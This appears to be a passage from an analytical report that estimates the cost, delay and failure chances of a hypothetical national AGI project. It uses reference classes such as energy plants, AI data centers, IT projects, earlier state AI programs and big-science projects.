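About 55% of the nuclear projects ran at least 50% over budget, and Friedemann quotes an average overrun of 204% for that group. This implies an average of about 17% for the others, so even the better nuclear projects did worse on cost than typical solar farms. Nuclear projects also took 65% longer than planned on average. In the data behind *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a fifth of the nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a separate Boston University study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries found a mean nuclear cost overrun of 102.5%.

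A $320 billion construction budget would grow to $323 billion with the average overrun for solar projects and to $704 billion with the average for nuclear projects. "Infrastructure" is therefore too broad to be a useful reference class until the forecaster decides which kind of infrastructure to use.

Flyvbjerg's explanation is that solar developers repeat a standard unit, while nuclear developers build something close to a one-off. Factories make solar panels by the million, and crews install them the same way each time, getting faster as they go. A nuclear plant has many custom parts, and engineers usually adapt the design to the site. Each plant takes too long to build for developers to learn by trial and error, and few people build enough of them to become good at it. A nuclear plant also produces no electricity until it is finished, whereas a half-built solar farm can already sell power.

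Project size, rather than one-off design, could explain the differences in overruns, but the two are hard to separate because one-off designs tend to be large. In an older dataset that Grist describes, the average nuclear project had a capacity of 987 megawatts (MW) and the average solar project only 39. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, because fossil fuel plants averaged 710 MW in the same dataset but had a mean overrun of only 16% in the Oxford database. However, the Boston University study found that overruns were particularly common in projects above 1,561 MW, and several of the new AI campuses are larger than that.

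*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) also attributes much of the delay and cost overrun to a lack of standardization, in supply chains as well as designs. Locatelli thinks reference class forecasting does not apply if a new plant's design is radically different from earlier ones. If the differences are smaller, he recommends comparing construction times, since these need no adjustment for inflation or financing. Narrowing the reference class also soon leaves little data. The UK's National Infrastructure Commission published separate nuclear forecasts for first-of-a-kind and repeat designs, and its first-of-a-kind schedule forecast relied on five projects.

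### Which of the two a data center resembles

Like a solar farm, the inside of an AI data center is made up of many repeated units. The Abilene site has eight buildings with about 50,000 chips each, and contractors fill them with rows of identical racks. In April 2026, the first two buildings were running while work continued on the rest.

The power supply is much less standard. A developer may have to negotiate a grid connection, find gas turbines, or run a pipeline across someone else's land, and success at one site doesn't guarantee success at the next. The design inside the building can also change. The operator Core Scientific blamed delays at its campus in Denton, Texas, on permits, weather, construction problems, and changes to the infrastructure for Nvidia's new GB200 chips.

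A national project might also benefit less than a cloud company from finishing one building at a time. A cloud company can rent out each building as it opens. If the project depends on one enormous training run, a campus at half capacity can support only smaller runs or a slower version of the large one.

About two-thirds of the money would go on equipment that resembles solar panels. The other third would go on ordinary buildings, which contractors can repeat, and power projects, which they often can't. The power projects can still delay everything else.

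### Delays at AI data centers

The research firm Sightline Climate counted 110 large data centers due to open in 2025, and 26% were late. Developers quietly changed the target dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). For 2026, Sightline expected 30% to 50% to be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) noted that up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction in February, even though a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

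Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, strongly disputed the forecast for 2026. They argued that most of the supposedly late capacity had only been announced in press releases, by inexperienced developers who had no financing or equipment on order and were never going to open in 2026. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America had changed by only about 1% in six months. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells that forecast, and its stability doesn't show that sites are opening on the dates their owners announced, because the forecasters may have allowed for delays from the start.

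Both sides agree that newer developers have the worst delays. A new federal agency would be an inexperienced developer if it built the infrastructure itself, but it could instead hire an experienced one, such as Amazon or Google.

Overoptimistic baselines account for some of the delays. One developer in New Jersey promised the first 50 MW of a campus in four months and took ten or eleven. That is a schedule overrun of at least 150%, yet Knuhtsen and colleagues consider the construction time very fast by industry standards. Some sites do open on time. Galaxy, which has a campus in West Texas, announced in July 2026 that it had delivered its first 133 MW on schedule.

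Stargate's record is mixed. Construction at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, and OpenAI's partners expected to finish in mid-2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November, a delay of about 15% on a build expected to take just over two years. The Information reports that the grid can supply only eight buildings there until someone builds new transmission lines. Transformers were so hard to get that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own.

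The $165 billion site in New Mexico has had much more trouble. Its developers planned to begin operating in late 2026, using on-site gas turbines for power. State regulators found that the turbines could emit far more pollution than the application allowed for, and in April 2026 Oracle, the site's main tenant, switched to fuel cells. These are cleaner but still need gas, and the pipeline to supply it had not been built. New Mexico twice refused the pipeline's route, and the project was delayed from August 2026 to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

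In September Oracle sent the developer of the New Mexico data center a force majeure notice, which would let Oracle delay payments if energy problems pushed the site past its 2028 target. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle insisted the project was still on schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected completion in late 2028, but Knuhtsen and colleagues did not expect the site to have any power until 2029.

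There is much less evidence on cost overruns, because companies rarely publish both a budget and a final cost for the same site. The four largest spenders raised their combined plans for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October, but they may have decided to buy more. Delays can also make spending look lower for a while, as when Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

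### How far construction records apply

Construction records are useful for forecasting when a project's data centers will open and how much they will cost, but not whether anyone can use them to build AGI. Engineers know how much electricity a finished power station will produce, but nobody knows how much computing AIR-10 requires, or whether more computing would be enough without new ideas.

A government could also remove some causes of delay that private developers can't. Congress could exempt the project from certain reviews, and officials could put it on federal land, which might have avoided much of the trouble in New Mexico. Priority orders for turbines and transformers would help the project, but mostly by taking them from other buyers. If those buyers were the AI companies, this would slow down the firms whose researchers and software the government needed.

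This class differs from roads and reactors because chips become obsolete quickly. In Epoch AI's model, annual costs rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion per gigawatt if computing hardware lasts only three years. A railway that opens three years late is still new, but a project that bought its chips early and then waited three years for power would own aging computers and might have to replace the most expensive part of its investment.

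### Forecast for the construction share

Suppose the plan is to have the data centers running by the end of the third year, leaving a year for final training and testing. This is a normal pace for companies. Epoch AI found that large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, and most of the later Stargate sites are scheduled to take about three years. A delay like Abilene's would add five months, and an average nuclear delay would add two years. A reasonable central guess is that most of the capacity arrives nine months late, so the whole project takes nearly five years even if the research goes to plan. One or two sites could easily be much later.

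The average cost overrun for solar projects can serve as an estimate for the computing hardware, and the fossil fuel average as an estimate for the buildings and power. Weighted by budget share, these give an overrun of about 6%, or a final cost of $339 billion. Using the nuclear average for the buildings and power instead gives 39%, or $445 billion. The overrun will probably be nearer the lower figure, but a buyer this large would push up prices, so about 15% seems reasonable, or roughly $370 billion. The chance of an overrun above 50% is perhaps one in ten, far lower than for nuclear plants and probably lower than for the project's software.

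None of this gives a usable figure for the chance that a project stops before reaching AIR-10. Latitude Media reports that Sightline, which was tracking 777 data center projects announced since January 2024, had counted only nine cancellations by early 2026. That is about 1%, but most of those projects had had little time to fail, and their owners could find other customers for the computers if an AI model disappointed.

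## IT systems and earlier state AI programs

Data centers would take most of the example project's budget, but the product that has to pass the AIR-10 test is software. The other $80 billion, for research, software, staff and security, would pay for work that looks more like an IT project than a construction project.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), from Flyvbjerg's group, reviews four common explanations for why IT projects go wrong: the field is immature, software is intangible, goals are ambiguous, and people resist systems that change how they work. Intangibility and ambiguous goals would be serious problems for an AGI project. Nobody can look at a partly trained model and say how much work remains before it reaches AIR-10, the way an inspector can with a half-built bridge. Developers test their models constantly, which gives them more information than the managers of a payroll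 system have, but a rising test score doesn't show how far away the goal is. The goal could also change, because officials who started out wanting AIR-10 might ask for hacking tools or intelligence software once the early models proved useful.

The paper's data neither prove nor rule out the four explanations. The paper also suggests two others, custom-built designs and hasty decisions, both of which a crash AGI program would probably have.

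### The record of 5,000 IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached, some of them consultancies with many clients. As with the transport data, the sample probably favors well-run projects.

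The records include both estimated and final costs for 4,677 of the projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. In a later clarification, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report the overruns that raised the mean: 1,870 projects (40%) went over budget, and 495 (11%) cost more than twice their budget.

The worst overrun was on a project to customize workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. This project alone adds about six percentage points to the sample's mean overrun, because a $1,500 project has the same weight in the mean as a $500 million one.

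The 2025 paper compares 23 types of project, using cost data on 11,011 projects, of which 5,360 were in IT. Percival, summarizing the paper, reports that about 41% of the IT projects went over budget. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, use the same data and give a mean cost overrun of 73% for IT, with 18.3% of projects more than half over budget. Percival puts the average overrun in that last group at 453%, so these projects cost about five and a half times their budgets. The figures imply an average for all the others of:

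(73 − 0.183 × 453) ÷ 0.817 ≈ −12%

More than four-fifths of IT projects therefore came in somewhat under budget on average. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) reports that for other kinds of capital investment, typically between 10% and 60% of projects finish on or under budget. At 59%, IT is near the top of that range. The large overruns are concentrated in fewer than one IT project in five, and they are worse than those of most dams or nuclear plants.

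### The Pareto tail

Statisticians often describe very large overruns with a Pareto curve, the same kind that Prince and Smart used for NASA's worst projects:

P(X > x) = (x ÷ m)^−α

Here X is a project's final cost divided by its budget, m is the point where the tail begins, and α determines how quickly larger overruns become rarer. A smaller α means a fatter tail.

The mean is infinite if α is 1 or less (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*), and this is the condition that matters most for forecasting. Dividing the tail into bands, each covering costs ten times as high as the last, shows why.

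- If α is 2, each band contains a hundredth as many projects as the one before, at ten times the cost. It adds a tenth as much to the average, and the total settles down.
- If α is 1, each band contains a tenth as many projects at ten times the cost. Every band adds the same amount, and there is no last band, so the total grows forever.
- If α is 0.92, which Percival gives as the paper's estimate for IT, each band contains about an eighth as many projects. It adds about 20% more to the average than the one before.

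When α is above 1, the mean of the tail is αm ÷ (α − 1), where m is the point at which the tail starts. If α is 2 and m is 1.5 times the budget, the mean is 3 times the budget. The mean grows without limit as α falls toward 1.

Any real sample has a finite mean, but if α is 1 or less, that mean depends on how extreme its largest overruns happen to be, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. The published averages for IT have varied widely. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported a mean cost overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects. The 2022 study found 80%, and the 2025 data give 73%. These samples also differ in other ways, so the fat tail may not explain the whole change, but a forecaster shouldn't treat 73% as settled.

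The risk of disaster depends heavily on α. Suppose the tail begins at 1.5 times the budget, which 18.3% of IT projects exceeded.

| α | Share of those projects that also pass 10 times the budget | Share of all IT projects | Mean cost of projects in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 17% | 3.2% | Infinite |
| 1.3 | 8% | 1.6% | 6.5 times the budget |
| 2 | 2% | 0.4% | 3 times the budget |

### How fat the tail really is

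The researchers' 2026 paper says that they analyzed every project that went over budget, so their tail would start at m = 1 rather than at 1.5, which is just a convenient threshold for an example. A Pareto curve that starts at 1 with an α of 0.92 fits moderate overruns badly. It implies that 69% of over-budget IT projects exceed 1.5 times their budgets, but about 45% do. The estimate of 0.92 may still describe the most extreme projects well.

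The 2022 study is more cautious, although this is hard to see from its notation. The study uses α for the exponent of the density curve, which is 1 higher than the exponent in the formula above. Its best estimate of 2.3, for projects that cost more than twice their budgets, is therefore equivalent to 1.3, almost the same as the 1.33 in Prince and Smart's tail for NASA. With an exponent of about 1.3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so sample averages converge very slowly.

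Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the average IT overrun "does not exist". They based this on the far tail. When they started the curve anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the budget, the estimated exponent, α, was low enough to imply an infinite mean. But their fitted curve implies that only about 95 of the 4,677 projects lay beyond even the lower of those points, which is a small sample for inferring an infinite mean. The average overrun of 453% among the worst projects is also consistent with a finite mean, since a curve starting at 1.5 times the budget would produce it with an α of about 1.4. An α between 1.3 and 1.4 seems a better working assumption than 0.92, though 0.92 is a useful stress test.

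*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. Chen and Wang acknowledge that the world's total money is finite, but defend these models because they often fit the data better. In practice, a government project's cost is limited by how much the legislature will pay. With an α of 0.92 for costs above 1.5 times the budget, and an average of 12% under budget for all other projects, the mean overrun is 34% if costs are capped at five times the budget, 55% if capped at ten times, and 136% if capped at 100 times. A forecaster who quotes a mean for this class is therefore also assuming a limit on what the sponsor will pay.

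### Why software overruns spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest in the 2022 study that IT has a fat tail because its components depend on one another. Changing one part may require changes to the parts connected to it, and then to the parts connected to those.

They tested the idea with a simulated project of 300 components. About half had no connections, while one had 75 and another had 25. In each run, a randomly chosen component overran by a random amount, and the same overrun spread to every component connected to it, then to the components those affected. After 5,000 runs, the project overruns had a tail resembling a power law, even though the initial overruns did not.

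The simulation shows that dependence can produce a fat tail, but not that it produced the one in the data. The researchers let a component overrun by up to 280 times, the largest overrun in their records, and assumed that problems spread at full strength. The simulated tail also began at about 29 times the budget, much further out than the real one.

The mechanism is still plausible for an AGI project. A flaw in the training software could spoil a run on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a late change in the model's design could force engineers to redo the data, security controls and tests.

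### Government IT projects

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 public-sector IT projects, the closest match by owner. Their initial budgets averaged $130 million and their durations averaged 35 months. The typical project met its budget but took 24% longer than planned.

Eighteen percent of the projects went more than 25% over budget. Their median cost overrun was 130%, and their median delay was 41%. If costs had followed the thin-tailed distribution that most risk models assume, 99.3% of the projects would have finished between 30% under budget and 25% over. Each additional year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk, close to the figure Flyvbjerg found for transport projects.

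In the study, standard software had the highest risk of a large overrun, at 26%, compared with 18% for bespoke software. This counts against the theory that custom-built software is to blame. Perhaps agencies underestimate the work of fitting a standard package to their own rules. Whatever the reason, buying a company's existing model and adapting it wouldn't necessarily reduce an AGI project's risk of a large overrun.

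Some projects may have stayed within budget only by delivering less. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about half of public-sector IT projects had their budgets cut over the previous four years, by an average of 75%.

Like most overrun data, the 2022 study leaves out terminated projects, for which organizations rarely keep final figures. This can hide complete failures. In 1996, the UK's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters awarded a £1 billion contract for a new system to pay benefits at 20,000 post offices. They abandoned the project three years later, with the software unfinished. The last forecast was that it would finish three years late but only 30% over budget, so even a complete record of its costs would have made it look fairly ordinary.

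The best-known statistics on IT failure come from the Standish Group, a consultancy whose *Chaos Report* reported very low success rates. Budzier and Flyvbjerg say other researchers have since debunked those findings and criticized the opaque way the data were collected. The IT class therefore has extensive data on costs but almost no reliable data on abandonment. Government programs that tried to build intelligent machines are more informative about abandonment, although there have been very few of them.

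### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, with a ten-year plan. Its planners wanted computers that could reason from large stores of knowledge, converse in ordinary language, and translate. A new institute in Tokyo, led by the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, brought in researchers from the country's electronics companies.

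The project bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The institute designed special machines to carry out many of these inferences at once. The target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, and by 1992 the largest machines had reached roughly the bottom of that range.

The project's machines didn't deliver the promised conversation or translation that had made it famous, and Japan's computer companies showed little interest in selling them. Ordinary commercial computers had improved quickly in the meantime. The government had spent more than $400 million by 1992. It gave the software away to anyone who wanted it, then paid for two more years of work, partly to make the software run on standard machines.

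Whether the project failed depends on which goals one counts. The New York Times reported in 1992 that it had missed many of its ambitious aims. Fuchi replied that outsiders had exaggerated those aims from the start. The project's defenders could point to working parallel computers, a body of research on logic programming and a generation of trained computer scientists. That is a reasonable defense of the project as research, but the planners had promoted it with talk of machines that could understand people, and it produced none.

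### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese project. Levin and Maas describe the initiative as a pursuit of what people would now call AGI, at a cost of about $100 million a year until 1993. Adjusted for inflation, its ten-year total equals about ten days of spending on the example project.

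DARPA tied the research to three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It funded chips, computer designs and AI software at the same time, expecting advances in each to help the others. The vehicle followed roads at a test site in Colorado, but the Army never put it into service. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA had moved much of its attention from AI to faster computers.

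The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose book on the program Levin and Maas cite, judge that the program produced significant technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence. They also found that a shared vision wasn't enough to coordinate so many lines of research. DARPA's AI research did lead to a logistics planning tool that was far from machine intelligence but helped the military move supplies during the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials said that this alone had repaid 30 years of spending on AI.

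Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA had misjudged how close it was to the runway. Japan's planners arguably made the same mistake. Both programs relied heavily on handwritten rules, whereas today's leading systems learn from huge amounts of data. Those systems can now do much of what the Fifth Generation's planners hoped for, so the goals were achievable, but several decades later and mostly with different methods.

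The sponsors of both programs kept spending roughly fixed and let the goals shrink, so neither program is remembered for a cost overrun. This is why a forecast of an AGI project's cost is little help in predicting whether the project will work.

### How well an AGI project fits this class

Most projects in the IT databases install a system for an organization, commonly software for managing supply chains, business planning or personnel. The engineers usually know that such a system can work because other organizations already have one, and much of the difficulty lies in fitting it to the people who will use it. The typical IT project meets its budget, but that is probably too encouraging a precedent for AIR-10, which would require research whose outcome nobody knows.

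Another weakness is that the projects in the 2022 study were much smaller than the example project. Their median estimated cost was $0.7 million, and the largest was $594 million. The example project's $80 billion for research and software is about 135 times that maximum. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the tails of small, medium and large projects, but their "large" group was the top third of this sample.

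Most of the cost of an IT project is staff time, and a sponsor can keep paying a struggling team in small amounts for years. AI research also needs enormous computing power, so a failed training run is expensive immediately.

This class fits best where the project would do ordinary government IT on a large scale, such as connecting secure networks, controlling access to the models and moving data between agencies and contractors. It fits the search for new algorithms poorly. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programs are closer in purpose to that search, but there are only two of them, and they relied on what was known four decades ago.

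### Forecast for the example project

If the $80 billion share behaved like a typical IT project, it would cost about $80 billion. It would have an 18% chance of exceeding $120 billion, and a chance of roughly 2 to 3% of reaching $800 billion, twice the budget of the entire project. The unsolved research justifies a higher central guess, perhaps $100 billion. The published mean overrun of 73% would give $138 billion, but that figure depends on the tail. (Applied to the whole $400 billion, it would give $692 billion, which makes little sense when most of the money is for buildings and chips.)

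Congress would almost certainly stop paying long before the software cost ten times its budget. The extreme overruns in past IT projects should therefore count in this forecast partly as a higher chance of cancellation.

Schedules are easier to predict than costs. The example four-year project would take about five years with the typical public-sector delay of 24%, and about five years and eight months with the worst group's delay of 41%. The 2022 study also fitted a Pareto curve to the schedules of 962 projects, and its tail is thin enough for both the mean and the variance to exist. The curve implies that about a quarter of projects more than 8% late take over twice as long as planned, which would be more than eight years for the example project.

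The chance of stopping without reaching AIR-10 has to be estimated from the two AI programs. Neither achieved its original aim, and with no successes in two attempts, Laplace's rule gives a failure rate of 75%. That is probably too high for a project starting now, because today's developers have systems that already write software and do useful research, and DARPA had nothing comparable in 1983. About 60% seems fair, although with only two precedents it could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction.

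## Big science and long-sought technologies

Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative kept roughly to their budgets but missed their main aims. Big science, meaning research that needs machines or teams too large for one university, can fail in the same way because its sponsors are paying for a discovery. A contractor who finishes a bridge on budget has delivered what the sponsor wanted, but a laboratory can build its machine on budget, run every planned experiment and still not get the result it wanted. An AGI project could likewise open its data centers on time, complete its training runs and produce a model that fails the AIR-10 test.

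The class fits less well on scale. Levin and Maas put the Human Genome Project at about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars, the Large Hadron Collider at $475 million a year during construction, and the ITER fusion reactor at just under $2 billion. The International Space Station cost $11 billion to $15 billion a year. The example project would spend $100 billion a year, about 50 times as much as ITER, and one country would pay for all of it.

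### Four big-science projects

| Project | Original plan | Outcome | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion, finished by the end of 2005 | $2.7 billion, finished in April 2003 | Known method, work easy to divide |
| Superconducting Super Collider | $5.3 billion | Canceled in 1993, with the estimate above $11 billion | Rising cost, budget deficit, poor accounts |
| ITER | €5 billion, finished by 2015 | Unfinished; operation planned for 2034 | New kinds of components, optimistic planning |
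| Human Brain Project | €1 billion, ten years | €607 million, ten years, no simulated brain | Aim beyond the science, internal disputes |

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the three billion letters of human DNA. It cost 10% less than the estimate given to Congress, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), an announcement by the US institute that led the work. Both amounts are in 1991 dollars. The yearly budgets in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* total about $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003, so comparing that total with the estimate without adjusting for inflation would show a 24% overrun.

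Many scientists doubted that the project could succeed, and in 1988 its planners weren't sure that 99.9% accuracy was possible. But researchers already knew how to read short stretches of DNA. They needed to do it much faster and more cheaply, and 20 centers in six countries could work on different stretches at the same time. It also helped that a "finished" sequence could have gaps where existing technology couldn't read the DNA reliably. Fewer than 400 of these gaps remained in 2003. An AGI project could also leave out whatever nobody knows how to do, but AIR-10 might depend on those parts.

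The Superconducting Super Collider would have been the world's largest particle accelerator, with protons circling a 54-mile tunnel in Texas. In January 1991 the Department of Energy raised its 1987 cost estimate to $8.25 billion and promised to finish in 1999. In February 1993 GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) reported that the construction subcontractor was 51% over budget and 19% behind schedule, and that the project still lacked a fully working system for tracking costs. A second GAO document, also titled *Federal Research* (1993), warned in June that the total would exceed $11 billion, which is 108% more than the 1987 estimate and 33% more than the 1991 estimate, not adjusted for inflation.

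Congress canceled the collider that October, after the project had spent more than $2 billion. *Looking Back* (1993), an assessment from the American Institute of Physics a week later, also attributes the cancellation to pressure to cut the deficit and the lack of foreign money. Few people had attacked the physics. Sherwood Boehlert, who co-led the House campaign against the collider, called it "good science" that the country couldn't afford. Physicists later found the Higgs boson, one of the particles they had hoped to find in Texas, at Europe's Large Hadron Collider, so the cancellation is not evidence that the discovery was out of reach.

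Congress had itself added to the cost by providing less money each year than the department requested. GAO estimated that the limits would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion and lengthen the schedule. An AGI project that depended on yearly appropriations could have the same problem, and its delays would be more expensive because its chips would be aging. AIP notes, however, that the space station survived with many of the same faults and supported far more jobs in more parts of the country. An AGI project with data centers in several states could win some of the same political support, at least during construction.

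ITER, in southern France, is an experiment to show that nuclear fusion can work as a large-scale source of energy, though it will generate no electricity itself. Its target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds at a time. When the seven partners signed the agreement in November 2006, they expected to finish by 2015 for €5 billion (Johnston (2006), in *ITER fusion reactor gets final approval*). By 2010 the estimate had risen to around €15 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Inflation explains little of the increase, since the original estimate was equivalent to about €5.9 billion in 2008 prices. In October 2025 EU auditors put the contribution of Europe, which pays for less than half of the construction, at €25.8 billion (Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*).

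The length of the latest delay depends on which milestone one uses. A 2016 plan scheduled "first plasma" for 2025, and a 2024 plan has research starting in 2034, nine years later. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) uses other milestones, which show shorter delays. Full magnetic energy has slipped from 2033 to 2036, and the start of work with the final fuel, a mix of deuterium and tritium, from 2035 to 2039. This choice is reasonable, because the 2025 milestone was a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, and the machine that starts up in 2034 will be much more complete. An AGI project could have milestones like the 2025 one, such as an early model that impresses officials without being much closer to AIR-10. Measured from the 2006 agreement, however, the expected wait for a working machine has grown from nine years to 28.

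ITER's managers blame the pandemic, faulty parts, overoptimistic planning and components that nobody had made before. The reactor's volume and weight are nearly ten times those of the largest existing machines of its type. Assembly has gone better lately. Engineers installed the sixth of nine core sections in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)), and the last large component arrived in October (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)). The same revision moved the end of the project from 2042 to 2059, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

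The EU's Human Brain Project finished on schedule and under budget but did not reach its founder's goal. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and spent 39% less than the promised €1 billion, because the full funding never arrived. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said that it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it never simulated the whole brain, and that many scientists had thought the aim far-fetched from the start. In 2014 its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The board removed the leadership the next year.

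The project did produce useful science, including detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and personalized brain models that doctors are testing to guide epilepsy surgery. An expert panel that reviewed the project for the European Commission gave a strongly positive verdict, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS is the project's successor and has an interest in the result, but the panel was independent. The panel praised advances across neuroscience, which is not what Markram had promised. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the project would have been funded without such an ambitious goal. If he is right, competition for very large grants favors teams that promise things nobody knows how to do, and a competition to run a national AGI project could do the same.

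The number of failures in this class depends on how failure is defined. The Super Collider failed for political rather than scientific reasons. ITER is extremely late but may still work, and the Human Brain Project finished on time without reaching its main goal. If failure means ending without reaching the goal, as it does for the example project, the Super Collider and the Human Brain Project failed, the genome project succeeded, and ITER doesn't count yet. That makes one success in three, but this isn't a base rate because the projects were chosen to illustrate different endings.

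### How often a field gets what it is trying to build

One project may miss a goal that another group later reaches, so a project's chance of success differs from the chance that its research field eventually produces the technology. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate the second chance for AGI, with the added condition that the software cost no more than a human doing the same work. He deliberately ignored how AI works and how good it had become. He imagined someone who had been in isolation since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, and who had learned only how much effort went into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He then asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

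If each year counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule of succession implies that after 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of success is 1 in 66 in the next year and 20% by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this approach because in 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research very rarely succeeds that quickly.

His solution was to replace the 50% with a more realistic figure, the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first year of work succeeds. The forecaster also chooses a start date, which determines how many failed years to count, and a number of "virtual successes", which determines how fast failures lower the estimate. With one virtual success, the rule is:

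chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

Here f is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failed years so far. If f is 1/2, 64 failures cut the annual chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. If f is 1/300, the same 64 failures cut it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from 64 years of failure.

### The reference classes behind the first-trial probability

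Davidson used four reference classes to narrow down f.

| Reference class | What it implies for f | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
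| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 scientific or engineering advances, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Taken at face value, this record supports his optimistic estimate of 1/50, which gives a new field an even chance of success within 50 years. But the list leaves out fields that never succeeded, so it selects on the outcome. Davidson tried to correct for this with a conservative estimate of 1/300, which gives a 25% chance within a century. He thought anything below 1/3,000 would be too pessimistic for a well-funded field whose experts regard the goal as possible.

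Two of the other classes set upper limits. The first is inventions that changed work and society as much as AGI might, of which there have been very few. Davidson assumed two in history, spread the chance of another over time in proportion to technological progress, and got 1/130. This is an upper limit because AGI must be less likely than a transformative technology of any kind. The second class, technologies still under development in 2020, is a check on the method itself. If researchers were working on ten transformative technologies and each had a high first-trial probability, f, the method would predict that many of them would arrive within a decade. Davidson expected fewer than one in two decades, and set f low enough to avoid that prediction.

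Mathematical conjectures have the best data but the weakest connection to AGI. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But proving a theorem is not much like building a machine, and Davidson gave this figure little weight.

He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person's estimates could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

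### Davidson's forecast in 2021

The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 follows from multiplying the chances of failure in each of the 16 years after 2020. With one virtual success, a year that follows n failures itself fails with probability (1/f + n − 1) ÷ (1/f + n). Most of the terms cancel when multiplied, which leaves:

chance within 16 years = 1 − (1/f + 63) ÷ (1/f + 79)

If f is 1/300, this is 1 − 363 ÷ 379, or about 4%.

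| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |

Davidson got higher figures when he counted effort instead of years. His central estimate rises to 8% if an attempt is defined as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and to 15% if it is defined as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both inputs were growing fast, so he expected many more attempts by 2036. After combining the versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

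Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that Davidson's estimate depends heavily on a subjective choice of reference classes. The numbers support this criticism. Moving the start date from 1956 to 1945 changes the central estimate only from 4.2% to 4.1%, and halving the virtual successes changes it to 3.6%, but moving f across Davidson's preferred range changes it sixfold. He chose the four classes because he could get a limit or an estimate from each, not because they were the most relevant.

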